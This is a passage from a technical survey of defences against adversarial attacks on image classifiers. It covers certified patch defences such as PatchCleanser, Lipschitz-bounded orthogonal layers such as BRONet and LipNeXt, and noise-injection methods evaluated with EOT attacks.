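Masking is more effective when the attacker controls only a small part of the image. In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels in one region by any amount but can't change the rest. A printed sticker on a road sign is the usual example. The changes are often easy to see, so the perturbation budget limits the area of the patch instead of how much each pixel changes.

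A defender who knew where the patch was could remove the attack with one mask. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) showed that the defender needs to know only the patch's maximum size, not its location.

Suppose an attacker may fill any 2 × 2 patch of cells in a 7 × 7 image. The defender uses nine 3 × 3 masks, which start at row 1, 3 or 5 and at column 1, 3 or 5. The masks therefore span columns 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7. A patch that starts in column 1 or 2 fits inside the first span, one that starts in column 3 or 4 fits inside the second, and one that starts in column 5 or 6 fits inside the third. The same is true of the rows, so one of the nine masks always hides the whole patch.

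The masks must overlap. If they spanned columns 1–3 and 4–6, neither would fully cover a patch on columns 3 and 4. In general, masks of width p + s − 1 that move s cells at a time can hide any patch of width p.

The defender still doesn't know which mask hides the patch, and a majority vote could go wrong because the patch may be visible under the other eight. PatchCleanser solves this with a second round of masks, known as double masking:

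1. Classify the image nine times, with a different mask each time. If all nine labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, note the most common label and pick out every mask that gave a different one.
3. Keep each of those masks in place and add all nine masks in turn as a second mask. If all nine new labels match the label that the first mask gave on its own, return that label.
4. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

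Suppose the image shows a car, and a patch on rows 3–4 and columns 3–4 makes the classifier output "dog". Only the central mask hides the whole patch. It gives "car" and the other eight give "dog", so step 3 tests the central mask. The patch stays hidden whatever the second mask covers, so the label is "car" all nine times, and the system returns "car".

Now suppose the patch is weaker and only three masks give "dog". Step 3 tests each of the three, but one of the second masks is the central one, which hides the patch and restores "car". All three therefore fail the test, so step 4 returns "car".

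If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself, then no patch of the allowed size can change the system's answer. In the example, let c be the mask that hides the patch. With c applied, the attacked and clean images are identical, so the label is correct whatever the second mask hides. If all nine labels agree in step 1, they are correct, because one of them is the label under c. A mask that gives a wrong label can't pass step 3, because adding c restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, c passes step 3. If the correct label is the most common, step 4 returns it.

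The proof makes no assumption about gradients or what the attacker knows, so no adaptive attack can defeat it with a patch of the allowed size. To measure certified accuracy, researchers check the condition on labelled clean test images. The small grid requires 45 classifications per image, nine with one mask and 36 with two different masks. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, with 83.9% clean accuracy.

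The two figures differ because many images lose something essential when two masks cover them. Two masks can hide 18 of the grid's 49 cells. Using 2 × 2 masks at all 36 possible positions would reduce this to 8 cells, but checking one image would then take 666 classifications instead of 45.

None of this works against a perturbation spread over every pixel. Each of the nine masks hides 9 cells and leaves 40 that the attacker has changed. If the linear example's weights are spread evenly over the image, one mask lowers the largest shift in the score from 0.96 to about 0.78, and it also removes part of the score. Only a mask over the whole image would remove the entire perturbation, so none of the nine can serve as c. All nine masked images can then agree on the wrong label, which step 1 returns. Proofs of robustness to such attacks have to come from bounded layers or from averaging predictions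 over random noise.

### Patch defences for object detectors

Most patch defences try to find the patch and then cover it or smooth it out, but they don't offer a proof. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences, two of them certified, on systems that locate people in images. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, which they placed in 94,000 images.

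The table gives average precision for the nine defences without certificates. This score, out of 100, rises when a detector finds people and falls when it raises false alarms. The patches were made to fool the detectors, without accounting for the defences. The last column summarises the results when the attack also targeted the defence.

| Defence | How it looks for the patch | Average precision | Under adaptive attack |
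|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74 | – |
| NutNet | Generative model | 76.53 | Weaker than DIFFender |
| PAD | Segmentation by a large model | 76.12 | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.94 | Weakened |
| LGS | Sharp changes between pixels | 71.58 | Bypassed by smoother patches |
| Adyolo | Trained patch detector | 63.12 | Weakened |
| SAC | Trained segmentation network | 60.88 | Easily bypassed |
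| Jedi | Regions of high entropy | 58.85 | Held up relatively well |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activations | 56.71 | Held up relatively well |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.23 | Less affected than NutNet |

NutNet scored highest against ordinary patches and DIFFender lowest, but NutNet proved more vulnerable. The defences that held up did so for different reasons, some better than others. Zmask looks for unusually strong activations, and Jedi looks for regions with high entropy, meaning unpredictable detail. Zheng and colleagues point out that suppressing either property also makes the patch less effective. This is a real obstacle for attackers, although both defences started from low scores.

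By contrast, they explain PAD's resistance by the difficulty of optimising through its large segmentation model, and DIFFender's by the randomness of its diffusion model. If so, both defences resist attacks because useful gradients are hard to get. DiffPure seemed robust for the same reasons until attackers found better gradients, so a stronger attack might defeat PAD and DIFFender too. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, and in tests with printed patches it often mistook people for patches.

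Defences that learn what patches look like also depend on the patches used to train them. SAC scored 4.17 against one type of patch, but 71.29 after Zheng and colleagues retrained it on their own collection of patches, which didn't include that type.

Against a single patch on the YOLOv3 detector, the two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, scored 68.50 and 69.16, while the uncertified NutNet and PAD scored 87.42 and 86.57. Zheng and colleagues describe the uncertified defences as superior on this test, but the attack did not target any of the defences. An attacker who adapts to NutNet can lower its score, whereas the certificates hold against any attack that stays within their limits on patch size and number. ObjectSeeker obtains its certificate by trying out possible patch locations, and the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of patches.

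## Layers with bounded sensitivity

Proving that a network is robust to perturbations that cover every pixel requires a limit on their effect as they pass through it. One way to get this limit is to build each layer so that it cannot magnify a change.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a safe radius

Let F(x) be the list of scores that a classifier computes for an input x. The Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest number L for which

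‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂

holds for every pair of inputs. The local constant used in the analysis of pruning holds only near one input. This one holds everywhere, so a designer can work it out once, before any input arrives. An upper bound on L serves just as well in what follows.

Suppose the top class a leads the runner-up b by a margin M = F_a(x) − F_b(x), and an attacker adds a perturbation of length r.

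1. The list of scores moves by a distance of at most L·r.
2. The attacker closes the gap most efficiently by lowering a's score and raising b's by the same amount t. The gap then shrinks by 2t, while the list moves by √(t² + t²) = √2·t.
3. Since √2·t can be at most L·r, the gap shrinks by at most √2·L·r.
4. The label can't change as long as √2·L·r is smaller than M.

The label is therefore safe within the radius

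(F_a(x) − F_b(x)) / (√2 · L).

The other classes start further behind, so the same radius covers them too.

With scores of 3 and 1 and L = 1, the radius is 2/√2, or 1.41. If a network with the same scores has twenty layers, each of which can magnify a change by up to 1.2, the best available bound on L is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and the radius drops to 0.037. The smallest budget in common use for these networks is 36/255, or 0.14, which is almost four times the second network's radius, so that network fails the test.

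A large margin does not by itself prove robustness, because multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten. Brau and colleagues compare two networks near one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network (L no greater than 1) had a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of 0.34.

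### What the certificate rules out

The derivation covers every perturbation up to the radius, so even an adaptive attack can't find one that changes the prediction. Gradient masking can't inflate the result, because the calculation uses no gradients. It needs only L and the scores from one ordinary run of the network, whereas certificates based on random noise need many runs and hold only with high probability.

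The choice of norm is the most serious limit. An ℓ∞ attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that amount. The resulting perturbation has an ℓ₂ length of 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74, which exceeds even a radius of 1.41. A certified ℓ₂ radius of 36/255 guarantees safety only against ℓ∞ perturbations up to 0.65/255.

The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same within the radius, though it may well stay the same for some distance beyond it. The label may still be wrong within the radius, and someone using the deployed system can't tell from the certificate whether it is.

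### Why the layers are orthogonal

The Lipschitz constant of a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W stretches any input. ReLU has a constant of 1.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Using the product would make every certified radius a quarter of what the true constant allows. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard for general networks.

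Spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weights by their largest singular value, does not solve this. The first layer would then keep the first value and quarter the second, and the next would quarter the first and keep the second. The product of the constants is now 1, but the pair returns a quarter of its input, so the margin shrinks by the same factor of four.

An orthogonal matrix avoids both problems. It can rotate or reflect its input but never changes the input's length, so all its singular values are 1. The product is exactly 1 however many orthogonal layers a network has, and nothing shrinks.

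The other parts of the network have to stay within the bound too. In a residual network, a block returns x + f(x), which can double a change in x even if f has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Batch normalisation divides each feature by its standard deviation, which magnifies features that vary little. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a software library of layers with bounded sensitivity, replaces the sum with a weighted average of x and f(x). Its normalisation subtracts the mean but does not rescale the features.

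### Parseval networks

Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks in 2017. As Brau and colleagues describe the method, it adds a penalty for each weight matrix to the training loss:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, the norm adds up the squares of all the entries, and β sets the strength. For a square matrix, the penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on the penalty turns each singular value σ into 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

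Running these steps to the end after every training update would take too long, so the method runs only a few. The classification loss then moves the weights away from orthogonality again, so they are only roughly orthogonal. If the largest singular value is 1.05 in each of twenty layers, the bound on L is 2.65, and the certified radius is more than 60% smaller than it would be with L = 1. The larger radius calculated by assuming L = 1 is not proven. Like the Deep Contractive Network's penalty, this one changes only the weights, so it is not an architectural defence in the strict sense.

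### Layers that are orthogonal by construction

A parameterised layer builds the constraint into its structure. Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and the layer multiplies its input by W = Φ(θ), where the formula Φ gives an orthogonal matrix whatever θ is. Two of these formulas start from A = θ − θᵀ, a matrix that changes sign when flipped across its diagonal:

- The Cayley transform uses W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.
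- Skew-orthogonal convolution (SOC) uses the matrix exponential, W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

In two dimensions, A has one free parameter, a. The Cayley transform rotates the plane by 2·arctan(a) radians, and SOC rotates it by a radians. With a = 1, the Cayley transform rotates it by 90° and SOC by about 57°. Because both layers only rotate their input, neither can stretch it, whatever the value of a.

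Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use a reflection instead. Their block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer has the weight matrix

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a free matrix with more rows than columns. W reverses the part of the input that lies along V's columns and keeps the rest. If V is the single column (1, 1), the input (3, 1) becomes (−1, −3), and its length is still √10. One such layer can't rotate the plane by 90°, but two can, because two reflections make a rotation. V must not be square, since W would then equal −I and the layer would have nothing to learn.

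The formulas differ mainly in accuracy and in how much computation they need. SOC has to truncate an infinite series, so the layer's Lipschitz constant can slightly exceed 1. LOT, another earlier method, finds a matrix square root by repeated approximation, and Lai and colleagues found that it sometimes lost orthogonality in training. Their own formula needs no approximation, and the matrix it inverts has only as many rows as V has columns.

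This is harder for convolutions, because making the small filter orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. The Cayley and BRO layers apply a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, and then make each matrix orthogonal. This takes a lot of memory. In a comparison by Lai and colleagues, a network of the same design could fit twelve BRO layers in memory, but only six Cayley layers or two LOT layers. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) avoids the Fourier transform by assembling each filter from small orthogonal pieces, and reports that training on ImageNet takes about 10% longer than with ordinary convolutions.

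### Training without leaving the orthogonal matrices

The training algorithm can also enforce the constraint. The weights start out orthogonal, and every update keeps them so. An ordinary gradient step would break this property, because orthogonal matrices form a curved surface and a straight step leaves it. The algorithm removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface. It expresses the rest as a skew-symmetric matrix A (one whose transpose is −A), as before, scaled by the learning rate, and replaces W with W·exp(A). Both W and exp(A) are orthogonal, so their product is too.

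*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduced the computation enough to make this practical for networks with billions of parameters. Large networks train with small learning rates, so A is usually tiny and the first few terms of the exponential series are enough. For the smallest updates, LipNeXt keeps only the terms up to A²/2.

Tiny errors add up, however. In two dimensions, the largest update computed only up to the A²/2 term stretches the input by about two parts in ten million. A hundred thousand such updates would stretch it by 2%, and a 2% stretch in each of 32 layers would nearly double L. LipNeXt therefore resets all the singular values to 1 after every pass through the training data. Without the reset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

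Brau and colleagues know of no update of this kind for convolution filters, and LipNeXt has no convolutions. Each of its blocks mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix and shifts a quarter of them by one pixel, some in each of four directions. It then undoes the mixing and applies a second orthogonal matrix. Shifting values does not change their overall length. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. The shifts let the network relate neighbouring pixels, and without them clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

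### ReLU, MaxMin and the absolute value

Orthogonal layers preserve length, but ReLU does not. During backpropagation, a ReLU layer zeroes the gradient components of inactive units. If half the units are inactive and the gradient is spread evenly across all units, each layer multiplies its length by 0.71. After twenty layers, about a thousandth of the length is left. The score then changes a thousand times more slowly than L allows, so the certificate greatly underestimates the distance to the decision boundary.

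MaxMin takes its inputs in pairs and returns the larger value first. It turns (−2, 3) into (3, −2) and leaves (3, −2) unchanged. Since it only reorders values, it preserves the length of the activation vector in the forward pass and of the gradient in the backward pass. GroupSort does the same with larger groups.

The absolute value function shows the benefit. A first layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). MaxMin sorts the pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a final layer with the same two weights returns |x|. ReLU sets one of the two values to zero, so a final layer whose weight vector has the same length can return at most |x|/√2. Reaching that maximum requires a weight of 1 on the active unit, but which unit is active depends on the sign of x. If both signs are treated alike, each unit gets a weight of 1/√2 and the output is only |x|/2.

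This is a limitation of plain stacks of layers, not of ReLU itself. The residual block x − 2·ReLU(x) returns −|x| and has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

LipNeXt uses an even simpler activation, which takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. When the share is one half, the activation is equivalent to MaxMin apart from a rotation before and after, which the neighbouring orthogonal layers can learn. A share of three quarters worked best, but it beat MaxMin by only 0.5 to 0.8 points at the three certified radii on CIFAR-10.

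### Rewarding margin

A network can be 1-Lipschitz and still have certified radii close to zero, because the constraint limits the scores' sensitivity but does not create any margin. The constraint also limits how large the margins can be. Suppose a picture of a car and a picture of a dog are a distance d apart. The difference between the car score and the dog score can change by at most √2·d from one picture to the other, so the two certified radii add up to at most d.

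An ordinary network can lower its loss by making all its scores larger, but a 1-Lipschitz network can do so only up to a point. The loss therefore has to direct training towards the margins that matter. The hinge loss does this directly:

max(0, √2·L·ε − M).

This loss falls to zero once the image is certified for the budget ε. With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the correct class's score has to lead by 0.20. Other losses subtract a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training, so that it has to lead by more than that amount.

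Certificate regularisation, an earlier method for orthogonal networks, rewards every increase in margin, even on images that are already safe. The logit annealing loss of Lai and colleagues gives such images less weight by multiplying the usual loss by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class after the subtraction. The factor is about 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.00001 at p = 0.9, so training concentrates on images with narrow margins.

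On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with the ordinary loss, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. On ImageNet, logit annealing raised the certified accuracy of Lai and colleagues' network, BRONet, from 36.4% to 37.6% at 36/255. The larger BRONet for CIFAR-10 gained 0.4 points at 36/255 but lost half a point at 108/255. Lai and colleagues also support the loss with a theorem, but it shows only that a network of limited capacity can't have a training loss far below its error rate on new images, so the support for this particular formula is experimental.

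### Distance units for ℓ∞

The certificate has a version for every ℓp norm. For ℓ∞, the radius is M/(2L), with L also measured in ℓ∞. The √2 becomes 2 because the attacker can move both scores by the full L·r under an ℓ∞ limit.

Ordinary linear layers are poorly suited to the ℓ∞ norm. Their Lipschitz constant in this norm is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit. If a unit has 3,072 inputs with weights of equal magnitude, each magnitude must be 1/3,072 to keep that sum at 1. An attacker can still change the output by the full ε, but natural differences between images mostly cancel out, which leaves little margin between classes.

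ℓ∞-distance networks replace the weighted sum with a distance. Each unit stores a reference point w and computes

u(x) = max over i of |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

If no input value changes by more than ε, no distance |xᵢ − wᵢ| does either, and so neither does the largest distance. Every unit therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for any w, and so does a network built from such layers. With x = (0.2, 0.7, 0.4), w = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and b = 0, the output is 0.6, and an attacker with a budget of 0.03 can move it only between 0.57 and 0.63. If the top two class scores were 3 and 1, the certified radius would be 1. The usual budget of 8/255 requires a margin of about 0.063 between those scores.

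These networks are harder to train because only the largest difference determines a unit's output, so for each image the gradient reaches just one of the unit's reference values. The unit also ignores all the other inputs for that image, whereas a weighted sum combines evidence from all of them.

### Certified accuracy of BRONet and LipNeXt

The next table gives results for ℓ₂ budgets. "Generated" means that training also used synthetic images from a diffusion model.

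| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, generated | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
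| CIFAR-10, generated | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet, generated | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

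Extra data made more difference than the choice of layer. Generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12 points at a budget of 108/255. When Lai and colleagues trained seven kinds of layer in the same design, all with generated images, certified accuracy at that budget ranged only from 52.2% to 54.5%. The methods that needed more memory also had fewer layers, so even this small gap is not entirely due to the layers' formulas.

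On ImageNet, at a budget of 36/255, LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of a BRONet trained with generated images, which has less than a twentieth of the parameters. Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3 points, but their comparison excludes that BRONet. LipNeXt did not use generated images on ImageNet, so it might improve further. Its advantage is clearer at a budget of 1, where a version trained for that budget reached a certified accuracy of 22.4%, against 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier and much smaller network.

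The loss in clean accuracy depends on the dataset. The undefended CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench scores 94.78%, about 10 points more than the best LipNeXt trained without generated images and 2 points more than the best one trained with them. The second comparison favours LipNeXt, because the undefended network was trained without generated images. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's 57.0% is about 18 points below the ordinary ResNet-50 in the autoencoder experiments, although LipNeXt is far larger. Raising the training budget sevenfold, to 1, lowered LipNeXt's clean accuracy by another 16 points, to 41.0%.

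The certified budgets are also small by the standards of ℓ∞ research. An ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 1.95/255, about a quarter of the usual 8/255. No stronger attack can lower the certified 55.8% on CIFAR-10, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 73.71% that adversarial training keeps at 8/255.

### When the code is wrong

A coding error can invalidate a robustness certificate. Boissin and colleagues tested the layers in their library and found that a published activation, Householder, had a Lipschitz constant of √2 instead of 1 because a scaling factor was missing. In a network with ten such activations, the certified radii could be up to 32 times too large.

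Brau and colleagues describe a similar problem in estimating L. The usual iterative method for finding a layer's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. If the estimate is 2% too low in each of twenty layers, the radii come out about 50% too large. Methods that approach the value from above avoid this problem. Brau and colleagues also cite a formal analysis that found exploitable errors in a published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier declared 98.42% of the MNIST test images robust at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples within that distance were common.

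An attack can be a useful check on the implementation. If it finds an adversarial example inside a certified radius, the program has a mistake somewhere, though the theorem still holds. LipNeXt is worth testing this way because it trains with 16-bit numbers, and Brau and colleagues point out that the validity of its Lipschitz constant then depends on the precision of the arithmetic throughout.

### Attention has no finite constant

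Transformers, which include some of the most robust adversarially trained networks, do not fit this framework. In standard dot-product attention, the input is a list of vectors called tokens, one for each image patch or piece of text. Each token's output is a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on dot products between them. The input therefore determines both the values being averaged and their weights.

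Take three tokens that are single numbers, 0, s and −s, and leave out the learned matrices. The first token's output is the sum of exp(x₁xⱼ)·xⱼ over all three tokens, divided by the sum of exp(x₁xⱼ). At x₁ = 0 the three weights are equal and the output is 0. If x₁ rises slightly, weight moves from −s to s, and the output grows at a rate of

(1 + 2s²)/3.

The rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. No finite L holds for every s. If the tokens stay within a fixed range, a finite L exists, but in this example it grows with the square of the range. Layer normalisation, which most transformers also use, adds a similar problem because it divides by a token's spread, which can be close to zero.

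Brau and colleagues review several replacements. One uses the negative squared distance between two tokens instead of their dot product, which gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Another rescales the attention scores during training. LipsFormer (2023) replaces every problematic part of the transformer, using scaled cosine similarity for the attention weights, normalisation that only subtracts the mean, and weighted skip connections.

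These changes have been more useful for stable training than for certification. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt takes some of its overall design from the transformer literature but uses shifts instead of attention.

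## Random layers and averaged predictions

Randomised smoothing classifies an input by taking a vote over many noisy copies of it. The proof makes no assumptions about the network's layers, so even a transformer can have a certified radius. Simpler defences add noise to the image or inside the network but offer no proof, and much of their apparent robustness has come from the noise disrupting the attack.

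### What noise can do

Noise can help a defender in three ways. It changes the gradient from run to run, so an attacker who relies on one draw of the noise follows a poor direction. Averaging predictions over many draws smooths the decision function, which may remove small pockets of wrong answers near an image. Training with noise may also regularise the network, making it less sensitive to small changes.

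Two tests help tell these effects apart. Averaging gradients with EOT removes most of the protection that comes from noisy gradients. Switching off the noise at test time leaves only the effect of regularisation.

For the linear classifier from the earlier sections, noise achieves almost nothing. Suppose the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.2 to all 3,072 values. The gradient is w for every draw, so the attacker loses nothing. The average score is the same as without noise, so averaging changes no labels. With the usual logistic loss, training on noisy images adds roughly

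(σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · ‖w‖₂²

to the loss, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. This is at most 0.0015, while the loss itself is 0.69 at p = 0.5. Any sizeable benefit from noise at this level has to come from the non-linear parts of a network.

### Random Self-Ensemble

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) adds a Gaussian noise layer before every convolution. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 at the input and 0.1 in the later layers. To classify an image, the system runs the network several times with fresh noise, adds up the class probabilities and returns the class with the highest total. Accuracy on clean images stopped improving after about ten runs.

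The network has to train with the noise too. When Liu and colleagues added it only at test time, clean accuracy fell to about 20%. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports an even sharper drop for a network called ParamNet. Test-time noise of 0.01 did not hurt clean accuracy but gave no robustness, and noise of 0.02 reduced accuracy to chance. Training with noise restored clean accuracy. Raising the noise to 0.07 then improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

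Random Self-Ensemble did well against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which Liu and colleagues adjusted to account for the randomness. When the attack could make changes with an average ℓ₂ length of 0.21, it fooled the undefended network on more than 99% of images and the defended one on about 20%. Random Self-Ensemble did less well against a PGD attack. In a comparison in *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018), it kept 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while adversarial training kept 46.1% with a different network.

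Once the average distortion exceeded 0.93, averaging predictions over 50 runs gave lower accuracy than a single run. Liu and colleagues suspect that most of the noisy versions of the network were wrong at that level, which made the averaged prediction wrong too, while a single run could still be right by luck.

They also claim that training with noise is equivalent to penalising the Lipschitz constant. Their derivation expands the loss around zero noise and finds an extra term proportional to the trace of its second derivatives. That term measures curvature, and a loss that rises steeply in a straight line has no curvature but a large Lipschitz constant. They then assume that the loss is convex and replace the curvature term with the Lipschitz constant, which does not establish an equivalence. The linear example shows that the penalty can be weak in practice, since p(1 − p) is close to zero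 when the classifier is confident.

### Parametric Noise Injection

Choosing the right amount of noise for every layer by hand is difficult, so Rakin and colleagues let training choose it. Their method, Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), replaces each weight v in a layer with

v + α · η,

where η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights, and α is a number the network learns. PNI can treat activations or the input in the same way.

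With ordinary training, the noise scale α fell below 0.01 in every layer, and accuracy under PGD was 0%. Noise makes the training loss harder to reduce, so gradient descent removes the noise. It remained only with adversarial training in which the attack ran against the noisy network, and then mostly in the first few layers.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, PNI raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-20 under seven-step PGD from 39.14% to 45.94%. When Rakin and colleagues switched off the noise in the trained network, accuracy fell to 31.45%, lower than that of the network trained without noise. They repeated the comparison with seven networks of different depths and widths. With the noise switched off, six of the seven were less robust than the matching networks trained without it, so regularisation does not explain the gain.

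Rakin and colleagues argued that the noise was not merely spoiling the attacker's gradients. PNI showed none of the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, and it remained more robust than plain adversarial training even when PGD ran for 100 steps. But each step used the gradient from a single draw of the noise, and Rakin and colleagues did not report a test with EOT.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) ran that test on ImageNet in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, using 100 classes for ResNet-50 and all 1,000 for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. Every network was adversarially trained. The next table shows the results under ten-step PGD at ε = 4/255. When the attack used EOT, it took 25 draws per step for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S.

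| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| ResNet-50 with PNI | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S | 65.04% | 27.24% | – |
| DeiT-S with PNI | 68.77% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Popovic and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network, budget and type of noise. Under PGD with EOT, all 16 were less robust than the same network without noise. PNI made ResNet-50 more than six points less robust, although it had seemed to add almost ten points.

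The reason is probably that PNI's training examples were too weak, because their gradients came from a single random draw. The training examples for thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all were also too weak. PNI's higher clean accuracy is consistent with this explanation, since weaker adversarial training usually makes a network better on clean images and worse under attack.

### Random filters

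Random projection filters (Dong and Xu, 2023) replace some of a network's learned convolution filters. According to *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024), the network draws new random filters for each training example and, once deployed, for each input, while training updates only the remaining weights.

*Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (2026) applies the method to medical images and explains that the randomness makes the filters harder to exploit, even for an attacker with white-box access. This is the noisy-gradient effect, which EOT is designed to remove. There is no particular reason to expect a random filter to weaken a perturbation more than the image. The paper also warns that too many random filters make training difficult, so one of its two networks replaces only a fraction of its filters with random ones.

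*Distributional Adversarial Loss* also proposes a version that is easier to test. It trains several networks, each with different random filters fixed before training, and returns their majority vote. Nothing is random at test time, so an attacker can target all the networks at once, and any remaining robustness does not depend on hiding the random draws. The hope is that a single perturbation will rarely fool most of the networks.

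### Borrowing noise from the brain

Nerve cells respond slightly differently each time they receive the same signal, and some researchers think this variability helps to make human vision robust. VOneNet imitates the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images, in its first block. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes this block, which combines three ingredients:

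- Fixed Gabor filters respond to stripes of a particular width and orientation.
- Units modelled on simple and complex cells process the filters' outputs. A simple cell reacts to a stripe in one exact position, while a complex cell tolerates small shifts.
- Noise resembling a Poisson process then disturbs each response. Its variance grows with the response, so a unit with an output of 100 typically varies by about 10, and one with an output of 1 by about 1.

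An ordinary trainable network processes the result. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) calls the gain in adversarial robustness remarkable. It also reports that removing the filters for fine stripes lowers white-box robustness but helps the network handle blur. The filters therefore contribute to robustness as well as the noise. They could do so by extracting more useful features or by giving the noise more places to disturb the gradient. Comparing attacks with and without EOT, filter by filter, would help decide between these explanations.

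Independent noise in many units largely cancels when the next layer sums their outputs, but noise that pushes related units in the same direction does not. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) suggests that such correlated noise may improve robustness both to attacks and to natural changes in images.

In October 2026, the Hertie Institute for Clinical Brain Research in Tübingen announced that randomness can make artificial vision more reliable. According to the press release, idw's *Brain research* (2026), networks became substantially more robust to noise and targeted changes when they combined random silencing of units during training with feedback connections from later layers to earlier ones. The study appeared in *Patterns*. *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (Greco, D’Alessandro and colleagues,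 2025), a preprint with the same lead researchers and design, gives the details of the attack.

The networks had three convolutional layers and processed each CIFAR-10 image over ten time steps. Greco and colleagues trained ten copies of each of four types, with or without feedback and with or without dropout, which silenced each unit with a probability of 50%. The networks with and without feedback had almost the same number of weights, about 1.6 million, which makes the comparison unusually fair.

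The attack was much less demanding than the comparison. The preprint used only FGSM, with budgets from 0.01 to 0.05, and computed the perturbations on a separate two-layer network. The attacker therefore had no access to the defended networks, took a single step and did not adapt to feedback. At the largest budget, all four types of network scored roughly 34% to 40%. An undefended network would score about 0% under a white-box attack at a smaller budget, so these figures mostly reflect how weak the attack was.

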